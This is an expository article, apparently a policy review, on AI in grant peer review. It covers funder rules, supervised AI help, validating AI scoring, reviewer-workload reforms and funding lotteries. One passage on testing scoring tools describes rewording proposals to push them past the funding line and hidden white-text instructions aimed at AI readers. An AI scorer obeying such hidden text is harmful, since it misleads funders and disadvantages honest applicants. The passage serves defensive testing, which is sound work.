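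How long the rules last will depend partly on the reasons for them. NIH's 2023 notice relies mainly on confidentiality, arguing that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores data. A secure system would remove most of that objection. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* leaves room for such a system because it bars reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" tools. Even a secure system would not address the ERC's objection to delegation.

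All these rules are easy to adopt but difficult to enforce. DORA reports that funders mostly trust people to follow the guidelines. If UKRI upholds an allegation of misconduct, it can ban the person from applying or reviewing, even indefinitely, but someone has to notice the misconduct first. About a third of the physical scientists in IOP Publishing's survey had used AI in reviewing despite the publisher's policy against it. No comparable figure exists for ERC reviewers.

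Rules for reviewers can also fail to cover automated screening that happens before review. An assessor who rejected a proposal on a chatbot's advice would break UKRI's rule, but the duties it gives assessors don't apply to such screening. CRANE screened applications this way before it promised to review every application again. Most funders at the March meetings, however, prohibited AI in scientific triage.

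Roberts interprets REF 2029's rule limiting AI to internal administration as covering the whole assessment process. Universities' own preparations are separate from that process, and the historian's article was scored during those preparations.

### Strict non-delegation or supervised help

Supporters of strict non-delegation can argue that supervision tends to fail without anyone noticing. A reviewer who reads an AI summary first can't easily tell what it left out, and one who sees a score first may look for reasons to agree with it. Even the "la Caixa" Foundation's experienced checkers agreed to discard two eventual winners. An applicant is also entitled to the reasons that decided the case, and nobody can give those reasons if a model formed the judgement and the reviewer signed it.

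Shared tools also make reviewers less independent. Suppose each of three reviewers typically misses the fair score by 0.8 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 0.46 points. If all three consult the same model and their errors come to have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 0.65 points, about as much as with one and a half independent reviewers, even though the funder still receives three signed reviews. Applicants would also be able to practise on the model the reviewers use, instead of having to guess how three strangers would respond.

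Those who favour supervised assistance can argue that unaided review is poor. Reviewers of the same UKRI application agreed only weakly, and a reviewer with many proposals to read can miss errors that a current model would catch. A ban doesn't make reviewers read carefully, and it leaves conscientious reviewers without help while others use chatbots in secret. Funders then can't check which model those reviewers used or what it got wrong. On this view, a secure, approved tool that records every use would give applicants more information for contesting a review than a ban does.

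In 2025 ICLR, a machine-learning conference rather than a funder, randomly chose reviews to receive AI feedback, which pointed out vague comments and possible misunderstandings. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues studied more than 20,000 reviews and reported that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their review. People who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The trial measured the quality of the reviews, so it doesn't show that the conference accepted better papers.

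The trial tested AI help given after a reviewer has read the paper and taken a position. This is much easier to defend than a summary or score given beforehand, which is what most arguments for strict rules concern. The ERC nevertheless forbids reviewers to ask AI whether their review is missing important points, because deciding what is important is part of the judgement. That reason is coherent, but the ban probably does more harm than good if the tool is secure and the reviewer's first version stays on file. The case for banning AI first drafts and summaries looks stronger, but it also rests on argument rather than trials, because nobody has randomly assigned grant reviewers to work with and without them.

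### Testing a tool before it counts

*Funding by Algorithm*, the handbook for funders, draws on two years of work with 13 funders on three continents. It covers the reasons for using AI, the data, the technical work, and evaluation and management once the tool is running. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that many attempts to use AI in research bring no meaningful benefit and can expose people to bias or the loss of intellectual property. Their advice is based on experience and case studies, including a Swiss project that matches proposals to reviewers. Nobody has tested whether funders that follow it make fewer mistakes.

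The rewording experiments give funders a strong reason to attack their own scoring tool before applicants do. A funder could take 200 past proposals, have several models reword them over many rounds without changing the research plan, and count how many cross the funding line. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the scoring model, and even a good result would cover only the tricks it had thought to try. Watermeyer and colleagues mention one such trick, instructions in white text on a white page, which a machine can read but a person can't see. Software can remove hidden text, but it can't remove a persuasive style without altering the proposal.

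UKRI plans to start with a retrospective trial, working with the UK Metascience Unit to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose a grant in the trial, and UKRI has far more applications than outside researchers usually see. UKRI can measure how often the AI agrees with the human decisions, whether it gives the same answer when it assesses an application twice, and whether agreement is worse for some subjects or groups of applicants. It can also count how many funded projects an AI screen would have rejected.

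Comparing an AI's choices with a panel's cannot show which was right when they disagreed. Human panels also disagree with each other. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees in 2014, each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Suppose a UKRI panel funded 20 of 100 proposals, and the AI's top 20 included nine of them. If a second panel would have picked only ten of them, the AI agrees with the first panel about as much as a second panel would. To judge the AI's level of agreement, UKRI needs a second panel to review at least a sample of the proposals.

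Later results won't settle disagreements between the AI and the panel, because a project that the panel rejected may never have received the money to go ahead. New experts could review the disputed proposals without knowing whether the AI or the panel had favoured each one. They would also make mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't automatically favour the original panel.

The comparison could also overstate how well the AI predicts success. UKRI publishes summaries of the projects it funds, so a model's training data may have included the winners. The model would then be recognising those projects instead of predicting their success. Using applications submitted after the model's training ended would reduce the problem.

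Like other validation studies, the trial also doesn't measure how applicants and reviewers would react to the scoring. Adding reworded copies of old applications would show some of the ways applicants might respond. To see how reviewers respond, UKRI would have to give the scores to some reviewers and not others in a live competition, under rules that barred rejecting an application on its score alone.

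### Reducing the pressure on reviewers

The AI trial is one of eight measures that UKRI began to introduce in October 2026. The others are limits on applications, larger and longer awards for government priorities, more freedom for programme directors, interviews for riskier awards, review by fellow applicants, a first sort by UKRI staff, and a trial of weighting several criteria. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) quotes a new science minister calling funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

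Limits on applications often apply to universities. UKRI's venture doctorates competition lets each organisation lead only one application. If twelve teams at a university want to apply, the university must reject eleven through an internal process that UKRI doesn't see. Salmon cites a UKRI-commissioned review which warned that universities may have less experience of selection and make poorer choices. Universities could also use AI scores to choose between teams. The limit would then move the accountability problem from a public funder with published rules to universities, where researchers find out least about decisions.

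Since 25 September 2025, NIH has instead limited each principal investigator to six applications a year, with a few exceptions, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. NIH introduced the limit because some people had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI. But according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), people averaging more than six a year submitted a relatively low share of applications. For example, if 980 investigators submitted two each and 20 submitted ten each, a limit of six would remove 80 of 2,160 applications, or under 4%.

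Applications kept rising despite the limit. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round before the small-business deadlines, already above the record of 33,640 set in the May 2026 round. There might have been even more without the limit, but it wasn't enough to stop the increase.

NIH panels are coping by discussing 30 to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. If every meeting did so, 5,000 to 7,000 of those 35,000 applications would no longer be discussed. Applicants whose proposals are discussed also get less explanation, because they now receive a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points instead of a narrative summary. Applicants still receive written critiques from three reviewers.

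Under distributed peer review, applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. UKRI calls its councils' trials of it promising. Applicants could game the system by marking down rivals. If eight people score each proposal and one unfairly takes off two points, the average falls by a quarter of a point, which would change the outcome only for proposals near the funding line. In a laboratory experiment by Stefano Balietti and colleagues (2016), people made pictures and reviewed each other's. Competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement, which suggests that applicants would be tempted to mark rivals down. A funder can reward reviewers whose scores match those of others, an idea proposed in 2009 for allocating telescope time, but this gives reviewers a reason to mark down anything unusual.

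Under staff triage, an identifiable person makes each early rejection, but that person may know little about the subject. UKRI is still testing the idea. Since the Metascience Unit is supporting both trials, UKRI could have staff and AI sort the same past applications and see which rejects more of the good ones.

Interviews make it harder for applicants to win funding with a plan they don't understand, and UKRI forbids applicants to use generative AI during them. But interviews take up experts' time and reward people who interview well. Larger awards mean fewer competitions to run, but they also make gaming more tempting because each is worth more.

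### Letting chance decide the close calls

Reviewers can identify some excellent and some weak proposals but can't reliably rank the ones in between, so a partial lottery chooses among those at random. A funder with 100 proposals and money for 20 might fund the top ten, reject the bottom 60 and draw the other ten winners from the 30 in the middle, giving each of those a one in three chance. Moving from 21st place to 20th would then have no effect on a proposal's chance of funding, whereas under an ordinary cut-off it would raise that chance from zero to certainty.

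The lottery does not necessarily reduce the overall benefit of gaming. If rewording moves a proposal up five places, an ordinary cut-off raises the chance of funding from zero to 100% for the five proposals ranked 21st to 25th. In the lottery, the five proposals just below the top ten gain 67 percentage points each, and the five just below the middle group gain 33 points each. The total gain is the same, so applicants with no idea of their rank have as much reason to game as before. The lottery deters applicants who know they are near the line and for whom gaming is expensive, but rewording an abstract costs just a dollar.

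A lottery also lets a funder tell unsuccessful applicants the true reason for their rejection, which is that they lost a draw, rather than invent a difference between, say, 20th and 21st place. Drawing lots costs almost nothing. The main new temptation is for applicants to improve their odds by sending several merely adequate proposals, so a lottery works better with a limit on applications.

Several funders use lotteries to award some grants. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for its small Explorer grants since 2013, after checking that proposals are suitable. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to find proposals too close to the funding line to separate, and can draw lots among them. The British Academy began a lottery trial for its small grants in 2022. UKRI's eight measures don't include a lottery.

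The evidence on funding lotteries is mostly about whether applicants accept them. Of 126 New Zealand applicants who answered a survey by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), 63% supported the lottery for Explorer grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported using one for other kinds of grant. Only 39% of those invited replied, and winners were more supportive than losers. Most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, which suggests it may not save effort as hoped. To find out whether a lottery reduces gaming, a funder would have to assign similar competitions to a draw or a cut-off and compare the applications.

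In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), NIH says that peer review scores have "imperfect discriminative ability" and proposes to stop releasing the final ones. Applicants and NIH staff would learn only whether a proposal was in the top quarter, in the second quarter or not discussed. Officials would then choose among proposals using the written reviews and the agency's priorities. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, a scientific society, urges NIH to keep reporting the scores (AIBS, 2026).

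Like a lottery, broad bands would stop officials from treating a tiny difference in scores as meaningful, but officials would choose among the proposals in a band at their own discretion. Applicants would still get the critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on each criterion. NIH would use the panel's final score to sort proposals into bands, but neither the applicant nor the official making the choice would see it. If an official passed over the best-scored proposal in the top quarter for the worst-scored one in that quarter, the rejected applicant would have no final score to cite.
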